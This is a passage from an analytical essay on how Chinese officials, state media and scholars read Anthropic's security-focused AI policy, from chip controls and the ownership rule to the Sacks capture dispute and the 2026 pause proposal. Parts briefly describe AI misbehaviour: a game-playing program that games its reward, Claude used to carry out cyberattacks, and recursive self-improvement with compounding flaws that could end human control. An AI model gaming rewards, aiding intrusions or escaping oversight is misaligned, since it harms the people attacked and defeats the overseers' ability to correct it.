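Amodei denied that the controls were a way to "duck the competition". He said he did not consider DeepSeek's researchers adversaries, and that the aim was to keep authoritarian governments from gaining military dominance while letting everyone benefit from AI in science and medicine. He did not discuss how the controls would affect Anthropic, but a Chinese developer without enough chips could not compete with the company at the frontier.

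A Chinese writer can fairly quote this essay as evidence that the head of an American lab wanted his country to lead. It is weaker evidence that AI safety serves American hegemony, because the essay is about the military balance between states and hardly mentions accidents or loss of control. In his TMTPost column, She Zongming quotes Amodei as saying that the United States must deny China millions of chips to secure a lasting and decisive lead. That sentence is a recognisable summary, but it does not appear in the essay, which says only that such a lead "might" follow.

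### Advice to the White House

In March 2025 the companies sent the White House their advice for a national AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the aim of strengthening "America's dominance and leadership" in AI and titled one section "Hardening export controls to widen the U.S. AI lead". It asked for controls on the H20 and export restrictions on some model weights. It also wanted to close a gap in a new rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Buyers in the middle tier could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence, and Anthropic thought smugglers would exploit this.

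Anthropic also made a safety argument in the same submission, reporting that R1 had answered most of its test questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner was plainly malicious. Anthropic acknowledged that R1 did not itself have dangerous capabilities, and it reported worrying progress in its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It asked the government to develop the ability to test any powerful model, "foreign or domestic", and said that developers like itself should have to test their systems if there was evidence of critical risks. Its security recommendations did not include a ban on DeepSeek.

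Anthropic's comments on the three-tier rule were more openly economic. *Securing America's compute advantage*, published on 30 April 2025, argued that the rule would ensure that American firms built future data centres in America, and warned against losing that industry as the country had lost solar panel and battery manufacturing. It predicted that by 2027 countries with older chips could face training costs ten times higher. The prediction assumes that computing power doubles every two years. At that rate a tenfold gap takes almost seven years to open, so the figure implies a rival still using chips from about 2020.

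OpenAI's submission, dated 13 March, went further against Chinese products. Lehane (2025), by then OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, called DeepSeek state-subsidised and state-controlled and compared it to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. He warned of "significant risk" in building on DeepSeek's models in critical infrastructure, because the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate them. He also said Chinese law required DeepSeek to hand over user data on demand.

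Lehane said only that data centres in friendly countries "could" have to meet security requirements, including a ban on Chinese-made equipment "and models that violate user privacy and create security risks". It isn't clear whether this meant all Chinese models or only those that posed these problems. He was clearer about hardware. His list of ways to "expand market share" in friendly countries included coordinated global bans on AI infrastructure aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, such as Huawei's chips.

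The privacy argument is strong against DeepSeek's own app but weak against its open weights, because a company that runs R1 on its own servers doesn't have to send DeepSeek any data. The fear of hidden manipulation still applies to downloaded weights, and Lehane sensibly suggested that the government test foreign models for back doors.

He also asked for relief from state AI laws, citing SB 1047 as the kind he wanted to avoid. He argued that such laws helped China because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* pointed out that OpenAI and Meta were both using DeepSeek to justify policies they had sought before DeepSeek was known. For OpenAI, these included the freedom to train on copyrighted material.

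### The ownership rule

Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, but Chinese companies could reach it through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, published on 4 September 2025, closed that route. The new terms exclude any organisation controlled by companies from unsupported regions, including any that they own more than 50% of, directly or indirectly. A Singapore subsidiary wholly owned by a Shanghai company would therefore lose access, even if all its staff and customers were in Singapore.

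Anthropic said Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that their products might serve the Chinese military. It also said the excluded companies could use distillation to improve their own models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries. The post described China as an adversarial nation, and that phrase caused as much offence as the rule.

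CGTN (2025), the state broadcaster's international channel, carried an agency report in which an Anthropic executive put the cost to the company in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". The report also quoted Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who had worked in China for 15 years. He called this the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major American AI company, but thought the immediate commercial effect might be modest because many Chinese groups had already chosen domestic models. Cook was describing the market as a whole, so his view doesn't contradict the executive's estimate for Anthropic.

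### What officials and state media said

Mao Ning (毛宁), a foreign ministry spokeswoman, commented twice in March on bans covering government devices. On 10 March, she said China opposed moves to "overstretch the concept of national security" or politicise trade and technology (Mo, 2025, *China vows to safeguard companies amid potential DeepSeek ban*). She repeated the point on 18 March, after news that bureaus of the US Commerce Department had banned DeepSeek from their devices (Zhou, 2025, *China opposes politicizing trade and tech issues*). She was not replying to OpenAI, whose submission came between the two briefings.

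OpenAI cannot have started these bans either. The Navy's ban came in January, and Freifeld (2025) reported in *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say* that members of Congress had written to state governors on 3 March, urging them to issue their own bans. American officials had their own worries about a Chinese app, and OpenAI could appeal to those worries.

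The ministry responded similarly to Anthropic in September. A spokesperson said that China opposed turning science, technology and trade into political issues, tools or weapons, and that doing so was good for nobody. Both the spokesperson and Mao accused Washington and its companies of stretching "security" too far, which is a complaint about trade. Neither offered a theory of why an American company would want the restrictions, and neither put forward a capture or hegemony reading.

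State media did not always suggest the same motive. Global Times' *US Commerce dept reportedly mulls DeepSeek ban* (2025) cited an expert who saw the device ban as a sign of American anxiety about China's progress. In March, CGTN's *OpenAI targets China's DeepSeek in letter to U.S. government* (2025) reported that OpenAI had called DeepSeek's model a "significant risk". Lehane had applied those words to building on DeepSeek's models in high-risk uses, which CGTN mentioned only later in its report.

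In September, Li Meng (李萌) of the Chinese-language *Global Times* covered the ownership rule under a headline that began "Commercial hype!" (商业炒作). The article itself is fairly accurate. It gives Anthropic's military and intelligence reasons, mentions distillation, and says that the rule also applies to Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also reports that the decision would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which makes publicity a less likely motive.

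*Science and Technology Daily*, the science ministry's newspaper, responded with a new English-language column. In it, *Anthropic's Ban Fails to Curb China's Booming AI Industry* (Liang and Hu, 2025) presented the exclusion as a failure nine days after Anthropic announced it, which was too soon to know. The editor's note says the column exists to answer "some countries" that politicise and demonise scientific cooperation, but the policy was a private company's change to its terms of service. Treating the company's decision as a country's brings the column close to a hegemony reading, though Anthropic had invited this by saying that AI should "serve US and allied strategic interests".

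The claim that restrictions don't work has Western support, at least for chips. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (January 2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use computing power more efficiently. Anthropic replied in April that Chinese developers themselves called chip restrictions their main constraint.

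### Yao Shunyu's reasons for leaving

Researchers said less in public, but one of them, the physicist Yao Shunyu (姚顺宇), became useful to Anthropic's critics. He joined Anthropic in October 2024 and worked on the research behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He resigned on 19 September 2025, two weeks after the ownership announcement, and moved to Google DeepMind.

In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributed about 40% of his decision to leave Anthropic to its "anti-china statements", especially the recent one calling China an adversarial nation. He thought most people at Anthropic would disagree with that description, but he saw no way to stay. He called the other 60% "more complicated" and said he could not explain most of it because it involved internal information. He also wanted experience of more than one lab, and he still recommended Anthropic to physicists starting out in AI.

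The Chinese-language news report *“强烈反对”公司反华言论,姚顺宇宣布跳槽* put the anti-China remarks in its headline but also translated Yao's sentence about the undisclosed 60% of his reasons for leaving. Ten months later, She Zongming wrote that Yao had said bluntly that he left because Amodei was anti-China. This version presents 40% of Yao's reasons as the whole, replaces the company's statements with Amodei's personal hostility, and omits Yao's remark about his colleagues.

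Yao objected to how his employer, Anthropic, talked about China, and he went to another American frontier lab. Even if the quotation is accurate, it does not support the capture reading, because he does not say that Anthropic exaggerated dangers or wanted rules to weaken its competitors. His words do show that the company's language hurt it among its own employees, which a count of lost customers would miss.

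Another researcher, Liu (2025) of Hainan Normal University, argued for cooperation in *Global cooperation is crucial for DeepSeek and broader AI research*, a one-page item in *Nature*. The appeal resembles Xue Lan's later proposal for "safe zones" more than it resembles anything in the *Global Times*.

### Huang, LeCun and Hugging Face

The officials had their own grievance and did not need an American to voice it, but Western critics matter more in the technology press. She Zongming's 2026 column draws on Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang (黄仁勋) and on LeCun. It also lists Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, among the companies that signed that summer's open-weights letter.

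Nvidia had clashed with Anthropic since spring 2025. In the April post on the three-tier rule, Anthropic described smugglers who hid chips in false pregnancy bumps or packed them with live lobsters. Nvidia called these "tall tales", Fortune reported. TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My! Read NVIDIA's Criticism of Anthropic* quoted an Nvidia spokesperson as saying that "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". The spokesperson applied the capture critique to chip exports instead of safety tests and accused America rather than one company, so a Chinese official could have used the statement almost unchanged.

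In June, Huang said Amodei believed AI was "so scary that only they should do it", according to Fortune (2025). Reporters had asked him about Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, not about regulation. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang hits back at Anthropic CEO's warning* reported Anthropic's response that Huang was putting words in Amodei's mouth. She Zongming recounts a later exchange, from 2026, in which Amodei likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons, and Huang replied that he recommended Nvidia's processors to everyone and atomic bombs to no one.

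Huang has an obvious stake because Nvidia made the H20 for sale to China and loses customers whenever the controls tighten. Hugging Face depends on the models people share there. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond DeepSeek* that models from Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of the site's downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than the 15.8% for models from American developers. In September 2025, 63% of the new adapted models on the site were based on Chinese models. A broad ban on Chinese models would remove many of the models its users come for.

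LeCun was still at Meta for most of 2025, but Meta's interest in open models doesn't explain a defence of Chinese ones. Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama that September as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, so a ban aimed only at Chinese models would have helped Meta.

### Capture or protection

The fixed-cost argument of 2023 was about the size of developers, whereas the 2025 proposals target them by nationality. Alibaba and Tencent could afford safety tests, but passing them would not let the companies buy H20s under a ban or use Claude under Anthropic's terms. Capture theory fits a rule that burdens all small developers, but a rule aimed at one country's companies is closer to trade protection, which shields domestic firms from foreign ones. The last column of the table is inference.

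| Measure | Who bears the burden | Who probably gains |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory tests for powerful models | Every developer above the threshold | Large developers, if the cost is fixed |
| Ban on H20 sales to China | Nvidia and its Chinese customers | American developers of any size |
| Ban on Chinese models in allied data centres | Chinese developers and users of their models | American developers, including Meta |
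| Anthropic's ownership rule | Anthropic and its Chinese-owned customers | Competitors still willing to sell to them |

This distinction isn't always clear. An industry can capture trade policy as well as safety rules, and Stigler's examples included quotas on imported oil. A ban on Chinese models would also hurt small American companies that build on them. Anthropic's ownership rule fits neither category because it is a private refusal to sell that involved no regulator.

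Anthropic's proposed tests would still apply if an American start-up had released the same model, since it asked for tests of models "foreign or domestic", but OpenAI's ban would not. Some Western critics reached the same diagnosis in 2025. The Internet Governance Project (2025) described OpenAI's letter as neo-mercantilism, meaning the use of state power to win markets for national companies. It called the warnings about Chinese control a "tiresome trope", previously applied to Huawei and TikTok. A Chinese writer could cite that criticism directly, whereas Ng's arguments about start-ups would need a good deal of adapting.

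A company's nationality can still be a legitimate security concern. If Chinese law can compel a company to hand over data or alter a model, a government may reasonably keep its products out of a power grid, whatever the company's size. That concern doesn't justify expanding OpenAI's market share in friendly countries, which is why the wording of Lehane's list is so damaging.

The companies reply that their concern is military and political, and Anthropic can point to the revenue it gave up. That is some evidence for their claim, but the revenue estimate came from an unnamed executive, and Anthropic may have hoped to gain goodwill in Washington or protection against distillation, which it accused Chinese developers of in 2026. Anthropic also gave up revenue under only one of the measures. It does not sell chips, so it would lose nothing directly from a ban on H20 exports, and OpenAI would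 lose no sales from a ban on DeepSeek.

The White House did not follow all of Anthropic's advice. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic welcomed the plan, which reflected many of its recommendations, but still called strict export controls and transparency standards necessary next steps. The government was evidently more willing to accept the company's advice on energy and testing than its advice on chips.

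By August 2026, Yuyuantantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account that often signals official Chinese thinking, was itself demanding a clear line between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*. All parties would have to draw this line together. By asking for it, the account conceded that some of the threats are genuine. Drawing it jointly would also give Beijing a say in which American restrictions count as security measures, which the companies' 2025 proposals had not offered.

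## Autumn 2025: A White House adviser and Yann LeCun accuse Anthropic

A month after Anthropic cut off Chinese-owned customers, citing American security, the White House's AI adviser accused the company of trying to capture its regulators. The next month, Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for a cyberattack, and Yann LeCun accused the company of using such reports against open models. Chinese writers who distrusted Anthropic could now quote an American official as well as a famous scientist.

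### Clark's speech and Sacks's charge

The first quarrel began with a speech that Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published on 13 October 2025 as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, but said that when we turn on the light, the creatures are real. His favourite example was a boat in a video game that he and Dario Amodei had written about in 2016. The program steering the boat earned points for hitting a barrel, so the boat went in circles, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. Clark thought that a language model trained to be helpful posed the same problem, because its designers can reward only a rough approximation of what they want.

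He asked only that the public force AI companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. He did not propose licences or limits on open models. But a suspicious reader could seize on his remark that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things".

David Sacks responded on X by accusing Anthropic of a capture strategy built on fear. Pietsch reported that he also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". The idea had circulated in the administration for months. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vice President JD Vance had suggested in February that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. In May, on the podcast he co-hosts, Sacks had called loss of control and mass unemployment legitimate worries,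 but said Anthropic exaggerated them beyond the evidence because it had "an agenda". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account on a partisan site, quotes the exchange.

Together, these statements cover benefit, motive and exaggeration. The charge about state laws is the easiest to check. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reports that the White House had backed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Anthropic called "too blunt", and that the company endorsed California's SB 53 after the ban failed. So Anthropic did help preserve state regulation. The claim that it was "principally responsible" is harder to defend, because advocacy groups had sponsored SB 1047 a year earlier and Anthropic had pushed to weaken it.

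### Anthropic's answer

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei replied on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed out that the Senate had rejected the ban on state laws by 99 votes to 1, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's revenue threshold to protect start-ups. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

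The threshold is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, though it also shows that Anthropic helped design a law that would bind its larger competitors. The argument about customers is weaker. Anthropic could want many start-ups that build apps on Claude, which bring it revenue, and few that train competing models, which take revenue away.

Anthropic's history is the best evidence of its motives. Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark*, a column from June 2026, concedes that regulation often helps incumbents but argues that Anthropic's founders were worried long before they had a business to protect. It also says that the company's support for regulation helps it recruit the best researchers. If that is right, the warnings can be both sincere and profitable even if no law passes.

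People on both sides had interests at stake. Fortune (2025) reported that Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", was a partner in a venture firm that had invested in it. Sacks was a venture capitalist who had made much of his fortune from technology companies, and he served in the White House as a special government employee, a part-time status, according to Gizmodo.

Amodei's statement answered the charge about start-ups and also tried to show that Anthropic was the more patriotic party. He wrote that the real threat to American leadership was the sale of American chips to Chinese data centres, and he presented the loss of Chinese-owned customers as a sacrifice. A Chinese reader of the whole exchange would have seen both sides competing over who would do more to keep America ahead.

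### The espionage report

In November Anthropic announced that it had detected an espionage campaign in mid-September, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* quotes the company as saying that the attackers had used Claude "not just as an advisor, but to execute the cyberattacks themselves". Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, responded by calling for tougher AI regulation.

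LeCun told Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack. The attack was an odd example for LeCun's complaint that companies were using dubious studies against open models, because the attackers had used Claude, a closed model that Anthropic could monitor. If anything, keeping the model closed had not prevented its misuse, although it did allow the company to notice. LeCun also did not say in his reply who had carried out the attack.

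Security specialists had more specific objections. One consultant, who posts as Kostas T, complained that Anthropic had given no hint of the basis for its attribution and not a single indicator of compromise, a trace such as a malicious file or network address that would let defenders recognise the same attackers elsewhere. He scored the report "90% Flex 10% Value", The Stack reported. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, from Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, described independent researchers who questioned whether coding agents made unprecedented automated attacks possible.

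These objections do not refute most of the basic story. Kostas T complained that Anthropic had shown at length how Claude could help intruders but had published nothing that others could use or check. Outsiders therefore had to take the degree of automation and the Chinese connection on trust. Anthropic may have had good reasons to keep some details private, but it was asking for that trust while a senator was citing its report to argue for new rules.

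Later evidence makes the claim about automation more plausible. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multi-step attack on a company network. But the simulation had no active defenders, and a more capable model's success in it can't show what an earlier model did in September 2025. Anthropic (2026) described further operations in which attackers, including suspected state-sponsored groups, had used Claude. Because this evidence comes from the same company, it isn't the independent check on the attribution to Chinese attackers that critics wanted.

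Anthropic's espionage report also served a different purpose from a warning about runaway AI, since in it the company named a foreign government's proxies as the danger. On 2 December, Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, appeared before a Senate subcommittee with a statement entitled *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). The hearing shows that American legislators wanted to hear from Anthropic about China. This somewhat supports the claim that warnings serve the American state, but it doesn't show that Anthropic invented or exaggerated the attack for the legislators.

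### A "DMV for AI"

Sacks gave up his post as AI and crypto adviser in March 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) still described him as a key architect of the administration's AI agenda who was stepping back from daily work. By September he was co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, so he still had an official title when he attacked Anthropic's call to slow AI development that month.

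In August he had again accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, after Gavin Baker, an investor, said on the podcast that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei replied on X that whether regulation helps incumbents "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tried to design proposals that slowed frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage.

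Sacks objected to a proposed body that would test and approve models before release. Its supporters compared it to FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would be held in a queue, that "China's gonna win if we do this", and that the result would be "pure regulatory capture".

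These complaints are in tension, because a queue would delay Anthropic's models too. If only the most capable models had to wait, it would delay Anthropic more than a start-up. The queue would lead to regulatory capture only if waiting hurt competitors more, perhaps because they have less money to get through the delay or because Anthropic's staff helped to write the tests. Sacks might be right that it would hurt them more, but the joke about queues doesn't show this.

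The published rebuttal came from Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026). Kahn granted that big restaurant chains cope more easily with food-safety rules than small restaurants do, but noted that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and that hardly anyone wants the rules gone. The comparison works as a defence of regulation in general, but it is less relevant to competition in frontier AI, where entering the market costs billions of dollars and there are only a few companies. Kahn also answered the point about China, noting that Chinese rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than American ones. This weakens the picture of an unregulated rival, though a labelling rule doesn't delay a model's release.

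### How Chinese outlets introduced Sacks

It is unclear whether mainland outlets reported Sacks's October 2025 charge at the time, but by July 2026 She Zongming was quoting him against Anthropic. Ifeng's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), published on 15 September and based on a Bloomberg interview, is the clearest example of how a mainland news report presents him. The headline calls him a White House technology adviser, and the text gives his position on the President's council. The report mentions neither his career as an investor nor his wish for America to beat China.

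The report is otherwise fair to him. It includes his view that limited transparency and auditing standards would be a good idea if the auditors were truly independent, which his admirers tend to leave out. It also includes his complaint that OpenAI and Anthropic form a duopoly and were bargaining over safety to win an antitrust exemption. The term 监管俘获 doesn't appear. A reader would conclude that this official thinks AI companies should answer for their own products, and would have no particular reason to ask what he stood to gain.

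In November 2025 the Taiwanese financial site Anue (鉅亨網) told readers more about his motives in *別被恐懼綁架！AI沙皇警告* (2025), whose headline continues with his warning that strict regulation would only help China win the AI war. The article uses the term 監管俘獲 and sets out his plan for American success, which included supporting open source, leading in chips and computing power, and keeping exports fairly open. It presents the capture charge as part of a strategy against China. The ifeng report omitted much of this, though one article from each side of the strait can't establish a pattern.

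### How they used LeCun

Chinese outlets presented LeCun more as a scientist than as a participant in an industry dispute. On 24 November 2026 the news site Guancha published Han Haiyang's (韩海洋) *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), which introduces LeCun as a Turing Award winner and "godfather of deep learning". LeCun had reposted a video of Amodei testifying to Congress and accused him of exaggerating AI's dangers since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to outlaw open models and control the technology himself. A day later the technology site IT Home (IT之家) reported the same accusation in *“AI教父”杨立昆怒怼Anthropic CEO阿莫迪* (2026), which also notes LeCun's scientific achievements. Neither article mentions his years at Meta or the company's interest in open models.

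Han's headline has LeCun calling Anthropic's circle a "medieval cult", which combines two phrases that the article gives separately, "new medieval obscurantism" for Amodei's approach and "messianic cult" for the people around him. The article does note that the video dated from July 2023, and it quotes Amodei's argument that a company can monitor a model it controls and cut off a user, but loses that power once it releases the model openly.

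Han also tried to check LeCun's claim about GPT-2. OpenAI, where Amodei was then research vice president, at first released only a reduced version because it feared a flood of fake news. Han cites Cornell researchers who later scored the credibility of the model's text out of ten, giving the full model 6.91 and a smaller one released that August 6.72. These scores suggest that holding back the largest version achieved little by then. They don't compare the full model with the version OpenAI released in February, and they don't show why OpenAI delayed the release. LeCun's timeline slightly helps Amodei, because it has him warning about AI two years before he co-founded Anthropic, the company the warnings are said to protect.

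It is also unclear whether any mainland outlet used LeCun's reply to Murphy to answer the accusation that China was behind the 2025 attack. The articles from November 2026 don't mention the espionage campaign. LeCun's reply would have been weak support on that point, because he had criticized Anthropic's use of the report, not its attribution of the attack to China. A Chinese writer contesting the attribution would have done better to quote Kostas T on the missing evidence.

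In April 2026, Xinhua questioned another of Anthropic's cyber warnings. Its report, which a Hong Kong-based agency republished as *AI模型“克勞德神話”風波背後有商業算計？* (2026), asked whether Anthropic's alarm about Mythos was "fear marketing" to raise its valuation. The critic it quoted was Sam Altman, who drew a comparison with someone who announces a bomb and then sells you a bomb shelter for $100 million. Xinhua identified him as OpenAI's chief executive, so readers could at least see that he was a competitor. The report also included the British institute's results, including those that supported Anthropic's claims, and considered the evidence for the danger as well as Anthropic's motive.

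### What an official's charge adds

An accusation from Sacks is more useful to a Chinese writer than the same accusation from LeCun. Sacks worked inside the government that Anthropic was lobbying, and he would be hard to dismiss as a friend of Beijing. A writer can cite him to support the claim that Anthropic sought regulatory capture, while allowing for his own interests.

Sacks's October charge gives much less support to a hegemony reading. Eight days before he made it, he called himself a "China hawk" and said that the United States had to dominate AI, according to Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025). CIO Dive reported that he told an industry audience he wanted American technology to "become the standard", an ambition close to what Chinese writers mean by discourse power. *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*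 (Bove, 2026) reports that he warned in January 2026 that too much pessimism about AI could make America lose the race. Citing him therefore raises the same difficulty as citing Andreessen. He opposed Anthropic's safety proposals as a threat to American dominance, so a writer would have to assume that he was right about Anthropic's motives but wrong about the policy he was in charge of.

Sacks and Amodei arguably disagreed only about how to keep America dominant. Sacks wanted the world to depend on American technology, while Amodei wanted to keep the best chips and models away from China. But if opponents of AI safety rules want American dominance as much as supporters do, the wish for dominance can't explain why someone supports the rules.

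On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two of its models. The company could not check citizenship, so it blocked everyone. Three days later the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji (快科技) reported that LeCun said Anthropic had brought this on itself, under the headline *Anthropic长期警告AI风险换来出口管制* (2026). If LeCun was right, Washington had turned the company's warnings into a restriction on foreigners, which is stronger evidence for the hegemony reading than anything Sacks said in 2025. The order was also a bad result for a company supposedly using those warnings to win favourable rules.

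A Chinese writer looking for an American critic of American primacy could turn instead to Gary Marcus. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, he denied that regulation was the reason China was catching up and suggested that the United States consider working with China on AI for the global good. But in 2023 Marcus had asked the Senate to license AI, which makes him an awkward ally for anyone who wants to dismiss the safety campaign.

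## June 2026: How a Fudan University centre read Anthropic's pause proposal

Six weeks before She Zongming quoted a line or two from each of Anthropic's Western critics, scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai had discussed a similar group at length. The university's Center for Global AI Innovation Governance published analyses of Dario Amodei's policy proposals on 15 June 2026 and of Anthropic's apparent call for a pause on 17 June. Yao Xu co-wrote both. At the time, the US government was barring foreigners from using two Anthropic models, so the centre, which accused Anthropic of courting that government, also had to explain why it was restricting the company.

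### What Anthropic published

On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report by Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute. It is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help. Clark and Favaro wrote that this had not happened and was not inevitable, but could happen sooner than most institutions were ready for.

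Their evidence came largely from inside the company. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though they warned that this increase almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In one test, Claude tries to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Its average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. People still chose most of the research goals.

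Favaro and Clark feared that if AI systems built their successors, rare flaws in behaviour could compound from one generation to the next until people lost control. They thought an effective slowdown would probably be good, but only if several leading labs in more than one country stopped on the same terms and could check on each other.

Amodei published his essay "Policy on the AI Exponential" on 10 June. An executive order issued the week before had set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models. Amodei wanted compulsory tests by qualified third parties for models above a compute threshold, and government power to block releases that posed unacceptable risks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) called these ideas far more ambitious than anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to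 lock in its own dominance.

### A call or an option

Favaro and Clark argued that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models. Clark had told the BBC that the AI industry has a gas pedal but no brake pedal. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) presented their proposal as a request to use that option, saying that Anthropic "called upon major global AI laboratories to decelerate or temporarily pause".

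An Anthropic spokesperson made the same distinction in Business Insider's *Smart People Weigh in on Anthropic’s AI Pause Proposal* (2026), saying that the company was not calling for a pause but wanted its main competitors to have systems that would allow one. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants an international ban on superintelligence, agreed in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, but criticised the wording as deliberately vague.

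The centre probably took its wording from American headlines. Its reference list includes Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026), whose full headline includes the words "urges a global pause", and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer used a more careful headline, *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026). The centre explains the conditions accurately and prints the sentence about the option in full near the end, so a Chinese reader who read that far could have noticed the difference.

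One of the centre's main criticisms depends on this distinction. On 9 June, five days after the report, Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the centre saw a mismatch with the company's "public call to halt frontier R&D". But if Anthropic had asked only for the option to pause, releasing new models did not contradict its request. Clark had said on CNN, "We're going to keep building it." The accurate wording better fits ControlAI's complaint that Anthropic gets credit for caution without committing itself to anything.

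The centre also makes two smaller errors. It says the report warned of recursive self-improvement within two years, but the report gives no such date, and SiliconANGLE attributes the forecast to Clark. It also says a skilled researcher typically takes four to eight hours to achieve a 52-fold speedup, whereas Favaro and Clark wrote that a researcher would need that long to achieve only a fourfold speedup. The first error makes Anthropic sound more alarmist than it was, and the second makes Claude's result look ordinary.

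### Seven Western critics

The 17 June analysis relies on seven named Westerners. They do not all make the same kind of claim.

| Critic | Position | Claim, as the centre reports it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Co-chair of the US president's science and technology council | Anthropic wants government intervention to protect its position, and rules that suppress open models | Motive |
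| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Anthropic practises "fear-based marketing" | Motive |
| Gary Marcus | AI researcher | The evidence shows faster programming under human oversight, not self-improvement | Technical accuracy |
| Yann LeCun | Former chief AI scientist at Meta | Physical limits and the weaknesses of language models keep self-improvement far off | Technical accuracy |
| Holger Mueller | Analyst at Constellation Research | Anthropic may want to freeze the market in its own favour | Motive |
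| Rob Enderle | President of the Enderle Group, a technology consultancy | A global pause is practically impossible | Feasibility |
| Steven Murdoch | Professor at University College London | Anthropic defines safety narrowly and is flexible about national-security work | Consistency |

In a post on X, Sacks joked about signs that an AI lab was trying to get itself nationalised, such as comparing its product to nuclear weapons and then racing ahead anyway. "In other words, you want the government to save us from… you," he wrote. He was saying the public needs protection from Anthropic, but the centre has him saying that Anthropic wants protection for itself. He had made the charge about open models before, as SiliconANGLE reports, but the centre presents it as part of his response to the pause proposal. He does hold that view, so the centre's error is mainly about when he expressed it.

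Altman's accusation also predates Anthropic's report, as the centre acknowledges. The centre makes clear that OpenAI is Anthropic's main competitor, but it leaves out a post that Altman co-wrote the week after the report appeared, before the centre quoted him against Anthropic. ControlAI quotes the post's proposal for an international organisation that would make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed", which is rather similar to what Anthropic proposed.

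The centre fairly represents Marcus's main point in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*. He called the report "to some degree" a bait and switch, because it discussed losing control but demonstrated only faster coding by a tool that people still controlled. The centre drops "to some degree". It also omits that Marcus, despite doubting the evidence, said Anthropic's argument for slowing down AI research "should be considered".

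According to the centre's paraphrase of a post on X, LeCun objects that self-improvement would be limited by physical constraints and by how long things take in the real world. He also doubts that language models understand the physical world well enough to reach general intelligence. Favaro and Clark had partly anticipated him by listing shortages of chips and energy as possible limits on progress, though they thought a stall unlikely. LeCun had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture the previous November, but the centre cites only his views on the technology.

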